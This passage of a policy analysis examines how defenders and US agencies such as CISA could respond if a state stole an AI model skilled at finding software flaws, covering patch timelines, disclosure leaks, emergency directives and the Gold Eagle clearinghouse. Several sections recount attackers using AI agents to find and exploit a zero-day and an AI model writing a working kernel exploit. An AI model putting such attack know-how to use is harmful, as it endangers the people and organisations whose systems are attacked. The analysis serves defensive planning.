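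Detection rules like FireEye's would be only partly effective against a stolen model. Rules that recognise a particular tool are of little use, because the model can write a new exploit each time. But an exploit usually has to send something unusual to trigger a given flaw, and a rule that looks for this can work whoever wrote the exploit. Defenders could have the original model write several different exploits for each flaw it finds, and check that the rule catches them all. Such rules would be most useful for old devices that will never get a fix. Publishing a rule reveals the flaw much as a fix does, so security companies might first build the rule into their products in a form that is hard to read.

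Agencies could follow some of CISA's instructions on F5 equipment without a list of flaws. Taking management interfaces off the internet and retiring unsupported devices protects against flaws that nobody has found. Installing every new update within a week also protects against them, if the vendor finds the flaw before the thief uses it. Agencies could start all of these steps on the day the theft became known, before the defenders' search had found anything.

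## How fast fixes are installed and how fast attackers use them

Installing every update within a week would be much faster than organisations manage today, even for flaws that attackers are already using. The 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly data breach report covers November 2024 to October 2025, and CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* gives its main results for more than 13,000 organisations. They fully fixed only 26% of the KEV catalog flaws they had, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. That median presumably covers only the flaws that organisations fully fixed, which leaves out most of them.

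Some of Verizon's data came from Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanning. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion patching records, which count each flaw on each machine as one instance. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of its instances were still open in 2025, up from 27% in 2024. About 9%, or 47 million instances, had no prospect of being closed soon.

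Organisations closed 65% of instances within a month but fully fixed only 26% of flaws. The two results are compatible because a flaw is fully fixed only when every affected machine is fixed. If an organisation has 14 affected machines and each has an independent 9% chance of staying unfixed, the chance that it fixes them all is 0.91^14, or 27%. Real gaps cluster on neglected machines, so the close match with Verizon's 26% is partly luck. The lower figure matters more when a thief wants to get into one particular organisation, because he may need only one unfixed machine.

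Defenders don't seem to be working less. According to Abbasi, the median time from detecting an instance to closing it held steady at nine days, and organisations closed more instances than ever, but the number of instances rose from 296 million to 527 million in a year. Qualys sells automated patching, so it has an interest in saying that people can't keep up, and some of the growth may come from new customers. However, Verizon also found that the typical organisation had more KEV flaws to fix, 16 compared with 11 before. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that Verizon's data predates the jump in AI flaw-finding, so patching may have slowed further since.

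These figures probably overstate how fast organisations would install the fixes from a surge. Administrators have a reason to hurry with KEV flaws because attackers already use them, but most fixes in a surge would come with no such warning. In 2025 organisations had closed only 12.1% of instances by the time CISA listed the flaw, down from 16.6%. This suggests that most administrators wait for a sign of danger, though it is a rough guide because CISA lists some flaws on the day the fix comes out.

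### The equipment that waits longest

Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), from another company that supplied data, reports that nearly every product category had KEV flaws unfixed on more than half of affected machines. Development tools were worst, followed by software for running virtual machines and for managing computers remotely. Breaking into any of these can give an attacker control of many other machines.

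In Verizon's previous report, organisations fixed a somewhat larger share of the flaws in edge devices, the firewalls and remote-access gateways between a network and the internet. According to SecurityWeek, they worked hard on these flaws and fully fixed about 54% of them during the year. Verizon chose those flaws separately, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the 38% for the whole KEV catalog.

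Industrial equipment is much harder to patch because taking it offline halts production. A 2024 survey of 150 executives by the security company TXOne found that 85% of their organisations did not patch industrial systems regularly, and most installed patches quarterly or less often (SecurityWeek, *Organizations Still Not Patching OT Due to Disruption Concerns*). Cloud Security Alliance's *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* describes plants that still use Windows XP and controllers with firmware from 2009, where engineers may get one chance a year to make changes.

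SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* puts the median time from disclosure of an industrial flaw to a public exploit at 24 days in 2025. With quarterly patching, a new fix waits about 45 days on average for the next patching session, so the exploit is usually public before the fix is installed. The same report found that 26% of advisories offered no patch and 25% had the wrong severity score. In a surge, agencies also couldn't rely on CISA advisories to reach plant operators, because the security company Forescout found 134 vendors that had published flaws in industrial products without a matching CISA advisory.

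Unsupported software is also common outside factories. PHP is the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. In October 2026, about 73% of PHP installations on the internet ran versions that its developers no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. Some Linux distributions patch old versions, so fewer than 73% lacked security fixes. Owners of the installations without fixes had to move to a newer version and perhaps rewrite parts of their site first.

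### When the attacks begin

Google's security firm Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before the vendor released a fix, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*. In 2018, they began an average of 63 days after the fix, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

The mean can be −7 days even when most attacks start after the fix. Suppose attackers use four flaws 60 days before the fix and six flaws 28 days after it. The mean is about −7, but administrators had four weeks to fix six of the ten flaws. The estimate also leaves out the great majority of flaws, which nobody ever used. Rapid7, a security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

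Two cases from 2026 show how long attackers can use a flaw before anyone notices. On 28 April hosting companies switched off cPanel, a program their customers use to manage websites, because of a newly disclosed flaw. webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) reports that one of those companies had seen attempts to exploit the flaw since 23 February. A ransomware group used a flaw in Cisco's firewall management software for 36 days before Cisco disclosed it, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Both groups wanted money, and a ransomware attack reveals itself to the victim, so a spy could presumably have stayed unnoticed for longer.

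The fastest attackers try to use a flaw within hours of its disclosure. Moses, a security chief at Amazon, reports that groups linked to China did so in December 2025 with React2Shell, a flaw in a popular web programming toolkit.

Even perfect patching would leave attackers other ways in. Verizon found that exploited flaws were the entry point in 31% of breaches, up from 20%, and were more common than stolen passwords for the first time in the 19 years of its report. runZero's *Beyond bugs* stresses the other 69%, such as phishing and default passwords. A patching surge would do little about those, though a stolen model whose strength is finding flaws would also do little to help a thief exploit them.

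### What a fix gives away

An attacker can work backwards from a fix to the flaw more easily if the software is open-source, because anyone can read the changed lines, often with the programmer's note explaining them. If the software is closed-source, the attacker has to compare two versions of the compiled program, which takes more skill.

To exploit a newly fixed flaw, attackers once had to find the security fix among a project's other changes, most of which have nothing to do with security. They then needed an expert to write an exploit, which could take weeks. A model can read every change to a project on the day it appears, and many copies can try to reproduce a suspected flaw at the same time. Maintainers who slip a security fix in among ordinary changes therefore gain less time than before.

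Hacktron tested whether AI models could adapt an exploit to new targets, using PHP2Shell, a pair of PHP flaws that became public in October 2026. An exploit written for one server rarely works on the next, because the details depend on the PHP version and the application in front of it. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that frontier models adapted an exploit to a new target in hours, while the open models it tested failed. Hacktron expects that gap to narrow. The test covered only adapting a working exploit, which is easier than writing one from a fix.

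If the result holds more widely, a stolen model would help the thief exploit n-days as well as zero-days. He could turn each fix released in the surge into an exploit within hours, while attackers with open models would take longer. The adversary in Landolt and colleagues' game stopped reverse-engineering fixes once users installed them within about two weeks. If an exploit took only hours to build, the safe interval would be much shorter.

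### A Linux flaw from fix to restart

CVE-2026-98432, the Linux kernel flaw an Anthropic employee found, is an example of how long a finished fix can take to reach users. Attackers could use the flaw over a network without logging in. The dates below come from IT-Administrator's *Kernel-Lücke*, Mynavi News' *Linuxカーネルに重大な脆弱性、遠隔攻撃の恐れ* (2026), Hackaday and TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-98432*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
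|---|---|
| 5 October | Kernel developers add the fix, a four-line change, to the public source code |
| 15 October | They publish the flaw; fixed stable versions of the kernel come out at about this time |
| 27 October | Anthropic announces that an unreleased Claude model has written a working exploit |
| 31 October | Ubuntu and Red Hat still list their kernels as vulnerable, and a researcher has seen scanning that seems to look for the flaw |
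| 1 November | Red Hat releases fixed kernels for its main products |
| By 23 November | Ubuntu has released its fix too |

Most people get Linux from a distributor such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, which maintains its own version of the kernel and has to adapt and test the fix. Ubuntu's *Fixes available in -proposed pocket for CVE-2026-98432* says that the company tests on more than 2,000 models of servers and devices, and that it offered the fix early to customers willing to test it themselves. Debian, SUSE, Oracle and Amazon were faster, so the delay was not inevitable.

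The distributors also disagreed about the danger. The kernel developers and Ubuntu scored the flaw 9.8 out of 10, Oracle 8.1, Amazon 7 and Red Hat 5.9, according to CNews' *В ядре Linux найдена крайне опасная «дыра» 10-летней давности* (2026). Red Hat scored it low because an attacker has to get the timing exactly right. But a failed attempt only breaks the connection, so the attacker can keep trying, and Anthropic's exploit took full control after 53 minutes. By November Red Hat's advisory called the flaw critical. Four experienced companies couldn't agree on one much-discussed flaw, so they will disagree about many more in a surge, and customers of the vendor that rates a flaw lowest will get their fixes last.

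Some early mitigation advice gave less protection than it seemed to. Many sources recommended switching off multipath TCP, a networking feature that Anthropic's exploit relied on, but Ubuntu and Red Hat both warned that the flaw doesn't depend on that feature. Red Hat offered a firewall rule aimed at the flaw itself, though the rule might interrupt some legitimate traffic. In a surge, defenders will often have an exploit before they fully understand the flaw, and a mitigation that blocks only that exploit will not stop a thief who writes a different one.

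As far as anyone knows, little harm resulted. A security researcher counted about 2.1 million servers that strangers could reach through the feature Anthropic had used, but Hackaday saw no mass exploitation by the end of October, and TecAdmin knew of no public exploit in late November. Anthropic had kept its exploit private, and the model that wrote it was not on sale. A thief with a copy of that model could have started writing an exploit on 5 October, when the fix became readable, 27 days before Red Hat's customers could install it. Those customers then had to restart their servers, because a kernel fix has no effect until the new kernel is running.

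### Zero-days that attackers found with AI

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed someone had developed with AI. According to Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026), a criminal group had found a way around two-factor authentication in a widely used open-source administration tool. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* says the group planned to use it against many targets at once, but Google stopped them first. Google did not identify the model, though it thought its own, Gemini, was not involved.

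Amazon described a case in November in which AI agents acted more independently. An attacker gave a group of agents the addresses of servers at East Asian universities and the goal "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on them. The agents used Cairn, an open-source program for testing an organisation's defences. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon linked the attacker to China with moderate confidence.

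The agents mostly failed. They spent 16 hours on a database at one university and tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations at another, without success. At a third target they found MONAI Label, an open-source tool for marking up medical images with AI. About 11 minutes after they began mapping it, they were using a previously unknown flaw to write files on the server, and they later took full control. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) adds that a human stepped in for one session to direct the agents to attack a second network that ran the same tool.

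The eleven-minute figure covers one easy flaw in little-examined research software, and it leaves out the two days of the campaign in which the agents found nothing else. It does support the worry that a thief will look for flaws in software nobody has audited. The people running any surge would have to choose among thousands of tools like MONAI Label, and would probably give most of them low priority.

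The project released a fixed version on 22 November, 75 days after the campaign began on 8 September, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026). The project had published its security notice on 18 November, so the flaw was public for four days before the fixed version came out. CISA then gave federal agencies three days to patch.

Amazon learned of the attack because the attacker had left his Cairn server, which held a record of every prompt and answer, open to the internet without a password. After a theft of weights, a record like that would be very useful to defenders because it would show which flaws the thief had found. A careful state will rarely leave a server open like this, but less careful attackers do. Amazon was the fourth security company in about two months to find Cairn in real attacks. One of the others traced it to criminals who had broken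 into at least 27 companies and stolen more than 600,000 card records.

### Secrets that escape before the fix

Defenders in a surge would have to tell many people about a flaw before its fix was ready. PHP2Shell shows that such a secret is hard to keep even in a small group. The security firm Calif reported the problem to PHP's developers on 11 August 2026, and OpenAI found the same cause independently. Another firm, Wiz, reported its own findings on 24 August. All three used AI in their research or had help from OpenAI, which is a further hint that model-assisted searches converge on the same flaws.

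PHP's developers planned a coordinated release for 22 October. According to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos*, someone posted the flaws' catalogue numbers on a forum on 20 October, Calif published a demonstration video by mistake, and early on 21 October a software supplier released packages that already contained the fix. PHP's developers then brought the release forward to that afternoon.

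But Amazon's decoy servers had recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, before any of these leaks. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws. Several organisations, including French public bodies and the University of Vienna, took websites offline while they waited, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and then millions.

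Two weeks later, confirmed break-ins were still rare. The clearest case was a campaign that took control of 24 firewalls whose management pages run on PHP. Wiz had seen no successful attacks in its data, probably because each target needs its own version of the exploit.

A surge would involve hundreds of private vulnerability reports at once. If one in fifty leaked early, 500 reports would produce ten leaks, each giving attackers a chance to act before the fix was out. Telling fewer people would reduce the number of leaks, but it would leave out distributors like Ubuntu, which need time to test fixes. Fixes scheduled to come out together also need a plan for early release, because one leak may force defenders to publish the whole batch.

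### A thief who can read the reports

A state that stole the model might not have to wait for leaks to learn of new flaws. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. The ministry's reported treatment of Alibaba after Log4Shell suggests that it also expects early notice of flaws in other developers' products.

Early-warning programmes for security companies create a similar problem. Microsoft gives security partners details of flaws before it releases fixes, so that their products can block attacks from the first day. In July 2025 attackers broke into many organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. According to Mandiant, at least two groups used the main flaw before there was a fix, and at least three more used it afterwards. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating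 whether its notices to partners had reached the attackers. The timing fits a leak, but the attackers could also have found the flaw themselves, and no public finding has established which happened. Microsoft later stopped sending sample attack code to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government.

When the thief can read a vendor's reports, reporting a flaw may help him more than it hurts him. In the earlier example, he has found 200 flaws, defenders have found 500, and 180 are on both lists. Suppose a tenth of the defenders' reports go to vendors whose reports he can read. Those 50 reports describe 18 flaws he already had and 32 new to him. If the vendors fix 60% of the 50 in time, he knows all 20 that remain open, compared with the 18 he would have had if the defenders had told those vendors nothing.

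In this example, reporting helps only if the vendors fix more than 64% of the flaws in time, because the attacker did not already know about 64% of the reported flaws. With an overlap of 50%, only 20% of the defenders' flaws would be on his list, and the threshold would rise to 80%. He also learns from the reports which of his own flaws will soon be fixed, and he may use those first.

Defenders can report to exposed vendors last and send a tested fix with each report. This shortens the time when the thief knows of a flaw and customers have no fix. Defenders can also start with the flaws that the model finds on nearly every run, since the thief probably has those already and would learn little from the reports. Some vendors outside China may be exposed too, since a state that has broken into a vendor's systems, as F5's attackers did, can read the reports whatever the law requires.

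### Organisations with few security staff

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI will most hurt "trailing-edge organizations", which are companies with old software, few security staff and slow patching. Many of them have done little about security because attackers had no reason to bother with them. That was a reasonable risk while each attack took a skilled person's time, but AI greatly reduces the work needed for each extra attack, so more attackers will try. AI also shortens the time it takes to develop an exploit, so a company that reached today's best patching speed would still be too slow.

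There is some evidence that AI lets unsophisticated attackers work at scale. According to Moses, a Russian-speaking criminal used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, which Amazon describes as an example of this. The claim that small organisations are falling further behind large ones still rests mostly on argument, because Verizon's figures don't show whether this has happened.

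Small organisations don't have to patch everything themselves. A company that rents its email and accounting software from a cloud provider gets the fix when the provider installs it, sometimes within hours, as Google did on its own servers when one of its staff found Heartbleed. Phones, browsers and home computers update themselves. When the hosting companies switched off cPanel, they protected customers who had probably never heard of it, but not those whom attackers had reached in the previous 64 days.

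This reply is convincing for everyday office software. Cloud services also make the head start more useful, because a fix can reach every customer before the thief has studied it. The reply is less convincing for firewalls, factory controllers and programs written for one customer. A hospital that buys its email as a service, for example, still has to run its own scanners.

Automatic updates can also deliver malicious code. On 29 October 2026 someone put a malicious version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into the extension store of Cursor, a code editor. Users who had switched on automatic updates received it automatically. According to Hackaday, up to 5,000 people installed it in about eleven hours. During a surge, a thief who controlled one popular update channel could reach far more machines than through most flaws, so vendors would need to protect those channels before asking customers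 to accept faster updates.

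## What agencies can order, and the choices they would face

The US government can order faster patching, but only on its own computers. CISA issues two kinds of order that federal civilian agencies must obey. A binding operational directive sets standing rules, and an emergency directive tells agencies what to do about a particular threat. Neither covers national security systems or the systems that the military and intelligence agencies run.

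### The standing rule on deadlines

On 10 June 2026 CISA merged its two main patching orders into one. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the deadline for each flaw on four questions:

1. Is the machine exposed, meaning that strangers can reach it over a public network?
2. Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
3. Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
4. Does the exploit give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

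CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions, and each agency must answer the first for its own machines. The deadlines below come from *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide by CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

| Flaw and machine | In the KEV catalog | Not in the catalog |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed, automatable, total control | 3 days and a check for intruders | 3 days |
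| Exposed, total control | 3 days and a check | 14 days |
| Exposed, automatable | 3 days | 14 days |
| Automatable, total control | 3 days and a check | 60 days |
| Exposed only | 14 days | 60 days |
| Automatable only | 14 days | 60 days |
| Total control only | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| None of these | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets at least three of the four conditions, as Federal News Network reported. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* gave the example of a flaw that meets all four, which is one of the five combinations with that deadline.

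CISA's guidance sets separate deadlines for the check for intruders, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. An agency has two hours from the listing to decide whether a flaw needs the check. Within a day it should save whatever is in the machine's memory and then install the fix, and within three days it should report what it found. It should save the memory first because switching a machine off erases it and, with it, some of the evidence.

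The rule rates each flaw separately, even when attackers use several together. In October 2026 attackers combined three flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a remote-access gateway, to get into organisations' networks. CISA added two of them to the catalog on Friday 30 October. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) reports that agencies had until Monday to fix one and look for intruders, but until 13 November to fix the other.

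Agencies had until 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive, to start meeting the deadlines in every case. CISA was already setting three-day deadlines for individual flaws. It listed the PHP2Shell flaws on 26 October and told agencies to fix them by 29 October, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*. That deadline fell eight days after PHP's developers released the fix, because the three days began with the listing.

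CISA tested the rule on one large agency's flaws. About 1% needed a fix within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said CISA chose three days over one because it thought agencies could manage three. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the section behind the KEV catalog, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet that deadline today. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic". It also points out that CISA's guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them.

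### How the rule would treat a surge

Most flaws from a surge would fall in the right-hand column of the table, because nobody would have seen the thief use them. The 948 Linux kernel flaws from OpenAI's October scan are an example. Each gives total control of a machine, but only to someone who already has an account on it, so CISA would probably not count them as automatable. An agency would have 14 days to fix them on a public-facing server, and could leave them unfixed on an internal machine until its next major upgrade. It wouldn't have to check either machine for intruders.

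CISA could put such flaws in the KEV catalog without evidence of attacks. That would bring the deadlines forward, but administrators would lose a reliable sign of which flaws attackers are using.

A better option might be for CISA to change its answer to the question about automation. A thief with a capable model can automate much more of an attack than most criminals could when CISA wrote the rule. If CISA answered yes for every flaw, the deadline for a flaw that gives total control of an exposed machine would drop from 14 days to 3. No flaw could wait for the next upgrade, and the 60% or more that could wait at the agency CISA studied would be due within 60 days. This would add a lot of work for flaws on internal machines. CISA could limit that work by answering yes only for flaws that the original model can exploit without help, which defenders could test.

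FedRAMP (2026) has already gone further than CISA. Its new rules tell cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't.

### Emergency directives

An emergency directive could require steps that the standing rule doesn't, such as checking for intruders on machines whose flaws aren't in the catalog. Under the law quoted in CISA's *ED 21-03*, from April 2021, the government may act on a "known or reasonably suspected" threat that poses a substantial danger to an agency's information security, and may order "any lawful action" in running the agency's systems. A credible report of a stolen model could meet that test before any attack, as the F5 theft did in October 2025.

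The 2021 order responded to attacks on remote-access gateways made by Pulse Secure. Agencies had three days to find every gateway and run a tool from the manufacturer that looks for altered files. If the tool found any, they had to isolate the gateway and keep it switched on so that investigators could copy its memory. They also had to install every later update within 48 hours.

Agencies couldn't rely on such a tool alone after a model theft. The attackers who broke into Ivanti's gateways, the successors to Pulse Secure's, evaded the manufacturer's checking tool, according to the security firm Volexity. A thief could use the stolen model to look for ways around the tool too.

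Emergency orders can also speed up work that agencies have scheduled for later. In February 2026 CISA gave agencies 12 to 18 months to replace firewalls, routers and similar devices that their makers no longer support, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026). An emergency directive in September 2025 had required agencies to disconnect unsupported Cisco devices within days. An order after a model theft could do the same for unsupported devices from every manufacturer, though an agency without a replacement would lose whatever service ran through the old device.

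CISA can only issue directives to agencies about their own systems, including those that contractors run for them, so it cannot order a vendor to write a fix.

### Everyone outside the federal agencies

The law that lets CISA give orders is meant to protect the government's own information, so CISA can only urge software vendors, power companies and hospitals to follow its orders. It strongly encouraged state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure to adopt the steps in BOD 26-04, according to AFCEA, a defence and technology association. It also urged everyone else to take the steps its Cisco order required of agencies.

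The government has more influence over companies that want its business. Contractors have to follow the directive only if their contracts say so, but CISA has told agencies to review those contracts. After 7 March 2027, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of cloud providers that don't follow its new patching rules. Patches made under these rules can also protect a provider's other customers when it runs the same software for everybody.

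FedRAMP can also reach providers quickly. On the evening of 25 February 2026 it emailed all of them about an emergency directive on Cisco's networking products. FedRAMP's *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026) gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to act and report.

Industry regulators can also push companies. New York's financial regulator has told banks and insurers to review whether they need to find and fix flaws faster. But the plans for coordinating with critical industries are old, and nobody had revised some of them in a decade. In June, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to make CISA update the plans for 16 sectors.

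Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck told CyberScoop that CISA's directive joins similar guidance from Britain and India. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre mostly gives advice, as it did to F5's customers. After a theft, it could publish the same priorities as CISA so that vendors with customers in both countries would not have to deal with two lists.

### The executive order and Gold Eagle

CISA wrote BOD 26-04 under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order told CISA to issue directives within 30 days and to help state governments, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. Where appropriate, those tools can include "covered frontier models", the order's term for AI models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides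 which models qualify.

A developer can voluntarily show the government such a model up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create a mandatory licence. It lists theft by adversaries as a concern, but does not require developers to tell the government if somebody steals the weights.

The order also created a clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds, called Gold Eagle, which the government launched in July. It is meant to stop companies from scanning the same software twice, confirm that reported flaws are real, and coordinate the fixes. The White House (2026) claims that it works at "a speed and scale never seen before". Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts find the government's promises overblown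 but think the programme could help organisations choose what to patch first.

In a surge, Gold Eagle could help match lists from many searchers, but it would have to record duplicates as well as avoid repeated scans.

Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted at the launch that the administration hadn't said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Protecting that data would matter a great deal after a theft, because the clearinghouse would hold the list of vulnerabilities the thief would most like to see. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* points out that companies also have to trust Gold Eagle enough to send in what they find.

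Companies' willingness to share information about threats depends partly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects them from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they do. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), also from Wiley Rein, warned in September that the act would expire at the end of the month unless Congress renewed it. Without the act, a company's lawyers might spend the first days of a surge negotiating contracts to replace the lost protection.

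### Whether CISA has the people

CISA would have to run much of this with fewer staff. In *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026), Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs cited deep cuts to CISA's budget and workforce, and asked who would make sure that agencies really assess their risks instead of ticking boxes. CISA also issued the February Cisco order during a weeks-long shutdown of its parent department. MeriTalk's *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* quotes CISA's acting director on the strain this caused. So CISA can issue an order under bad conditions, but we can't infer from this how well it could supervise a hundred agencies for months.

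The number of reports would be another problem. Jay Gazlay, who manages CISA's work on vulnerabilities, said in October that Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. At ten minutes each, 200,000 reports would take staff about 33,000 hours, as much as one cabinet department spent on Log4Shell. CISA plans to have AI do the first sorting.

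Gazlay also said that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored" and that he needs proof of a flaw's effect before he tells anyone to act. That is sensible when attackers use only a small share of known flaws. After a theft, CISA could get this proof by asking the defenders to attach a working exploit to each urgent report. But a collection of exploits would also be a target for theft, so defenders might show each exploit to CISA without handing over a copy.

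### Whether to announce the theft

Before anyone can decide this, somebody has to judge that a theft has probably happened. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that proposed "differential access", has also proposed warning indicators and a rapid assessment council. For a theft, the indicators might include a large unexplained transfer from the servers that hold the weights, or attacks that appear to use the model. The council might be a few people from the company, CISA and the NSA who could meet within hours. Without such a system, the company might investigate alone for weeks, which its lawyers would probably prefer.

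Secrecy gives vendors time to prepare fixes, as it did for 67 days after the F5 theft. It also gives the thief no reason to exploit the most useful flaws immediately.

CISA can also keep an order quiet for a short time. On 2 April 2024 it sent agencies an emergency directive about the theft of Microsoft's corporate email, and it made the directive public nine days later. But a surge would involve far more people than that directive did, and the PHP2Shell fix leaked from a much smaller group than a surge would need. If vendors all released unusually large updates, that would also give the thief a strong hint.

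An announcement would help the people who have to write and install the patches. Volunteer maintainers might put their other tasks aside, and administrators would know why this month's updates are urgent. Organisations could also start looking for intruders.

A reasonable compromise is to work quietly until the first large batch of fixes is ready, then announce the theft when releasing them. The government should set a deadline for the announcement in advance, perhaps two or three weeks after the discovery, because there will always be another fix worth waiting for. If anyone sees the thief attacking, there is little reason to keep waiting.

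### Who gets the original model

Owners of private code need the model to search their code for vulnerabilities, which is a strong argument for giving many more defenders access after a theft. Withholding the model from them does not hinder the thief, who already has a copy.

The argument for restricting access is that other thieves could also get in. The people who used Mythos Preview without permission did so through a contractor, and each new organisation given access adds more contractors. If investigators don't yet know how the thief took the weights, widening access could also give him a way back in. The company could lower the risk by running the model on its own servers, logging every request and giving new users only the tools for scanning their own code.

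A security response can hurt defenders, as happened in June 2026 when the US government placed an export order on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew both worldwide. According to an unconfirmed claim, suspected Chinese access was part of the reason. Defenders using the two models lost them, although Anthropic later expanded access to Mythos 5. It is unclear whether the withdrawal also affected the Glasswing partners who were still using the older Mythos Preview.

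If the suspicion was about use through Anthropic's own service, switching the models off at least stopped the intruder. After a theft of weights, a shutdown would stop only the defenders, because the thief would still have a copy. An export order issued after a theft should therefore exempt a list of defenders from the start, including foreign maintainers and vendors whose software Americans use. To write the list, officials would have to decide which foreigners to trust, which would be hard to do in a day.

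A dispute between the government and the model's owner could also slow emergency patching. CPO Magazine described Anthropic as still on a federal blacklist while the NSA and CISA were reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in government code. An agency doing emergency patching needs a written exception to the blacklist, because staff who fear breaking procurement rules will work slowly.

### Which systems come first

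BOD 26-04 mostly puts exposed machines first. This is a good rule when attackers are scanning the whole internet for easy targets, as they did after Log4Shell. However, none of the four questions is about what the machine does, so an exposed server that holds a department's holiday photos gets the same deadline as one that pays pensions.

A state that has stolen a model will care how much harm each system's failure would do. It may also already be inside some networks, where it can use flaws on internal machines that the patching rule treats as less urgent. So there is a case for starting with the systems whose failure would do the most harm, whether or not they face the internet. But their owners patch slowly for good reasons, and a bad update to a hospital or a power plant could do the harm that emergency patching was meant to prevent.

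Defenders could choose what to patch by how exposed it is and what to isolate by how important it is. An agency can take a machine off the internet in an hour, which can also extend the deadline for patching it. If a flaw is exposed, automatable and gives total control but is not in the KEV catalog, the agency has 3 days to fix it, or 60 days once it has disconnected the machine. If the flaw is in the catalog, the deadline stays at 3 days even after the machine is disconnected.

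Taking a system offline means losing the service it provides. During the PHP2Shell emergency, CISA advised organisations that couldn't update to take their PHP systems offline. A university can do without its website for a week, but a hospital can't do without the system nurses use to check which drugs to give. The hospital may be able to block outside access to that system and let staff in the building keep using it. Owners should decide now which systems they could do without and for how long, because few will make that decision well during an emergency.

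Vendors also affect the order in which agencies patch flaws when they combine fixes. If one fix in an update is due in three days, agencies have to install the whole update by then. That speeds up the other fixes, but agencies have less time to test a larger change.

### Flaws that intelligence agencies use

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the US government's procedure for deciding whether to tell the vendor about a security flaw or keep the flaw secret for spying and other operations. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, officials from several agencies normally meet monthly to weigh the options. Every year, they review each flaw they have kept secret.

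A yearly review is much too slow after a model is stolen. It was defensible before because human researchers rarely find the flaws a particular group is keeping secret, at least by Ablon and Bogart's figures. A thief with a strong model could find many of those flaws in weeks and use them against the agencies' own country. EternalBlue showed how much damage one of these flaws can do.

The intelligence agencies would have a serious objection to disclosing every flaw they know of on the first day. They may need some of the flaws to find the stolen copy, watch what the thief does with it or disable the computers it runs on. If they disclosed them all, they might also lose their best chance of learning which flaws the thief has found.

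Agencies could use the original model to decide which secret flaws to report. Suppose an agency holds 50 and runs the model repeatedly on the software that contains them. If the model finds 30, the agency should report those, since the thief has probably found many of them and other defenders will report them soon anyway. It has a better case for keeping the other 20 secret. That case weakens over time, because the thief can keep searching or retrain his copy, so the agency should repeat the test every few weeks.

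The process also affects whether companies will cooperate. The Department of War, the renamed Defense Department, helps to run Gold Eagle and includes the NSA, so a vendor might reasonably wonder whether the flaws it reports will be stockpiled. The government could promise in writing that it will not keep anything companies send to Gold Eagle for use in operations, but a foreign vendor may not believe it.

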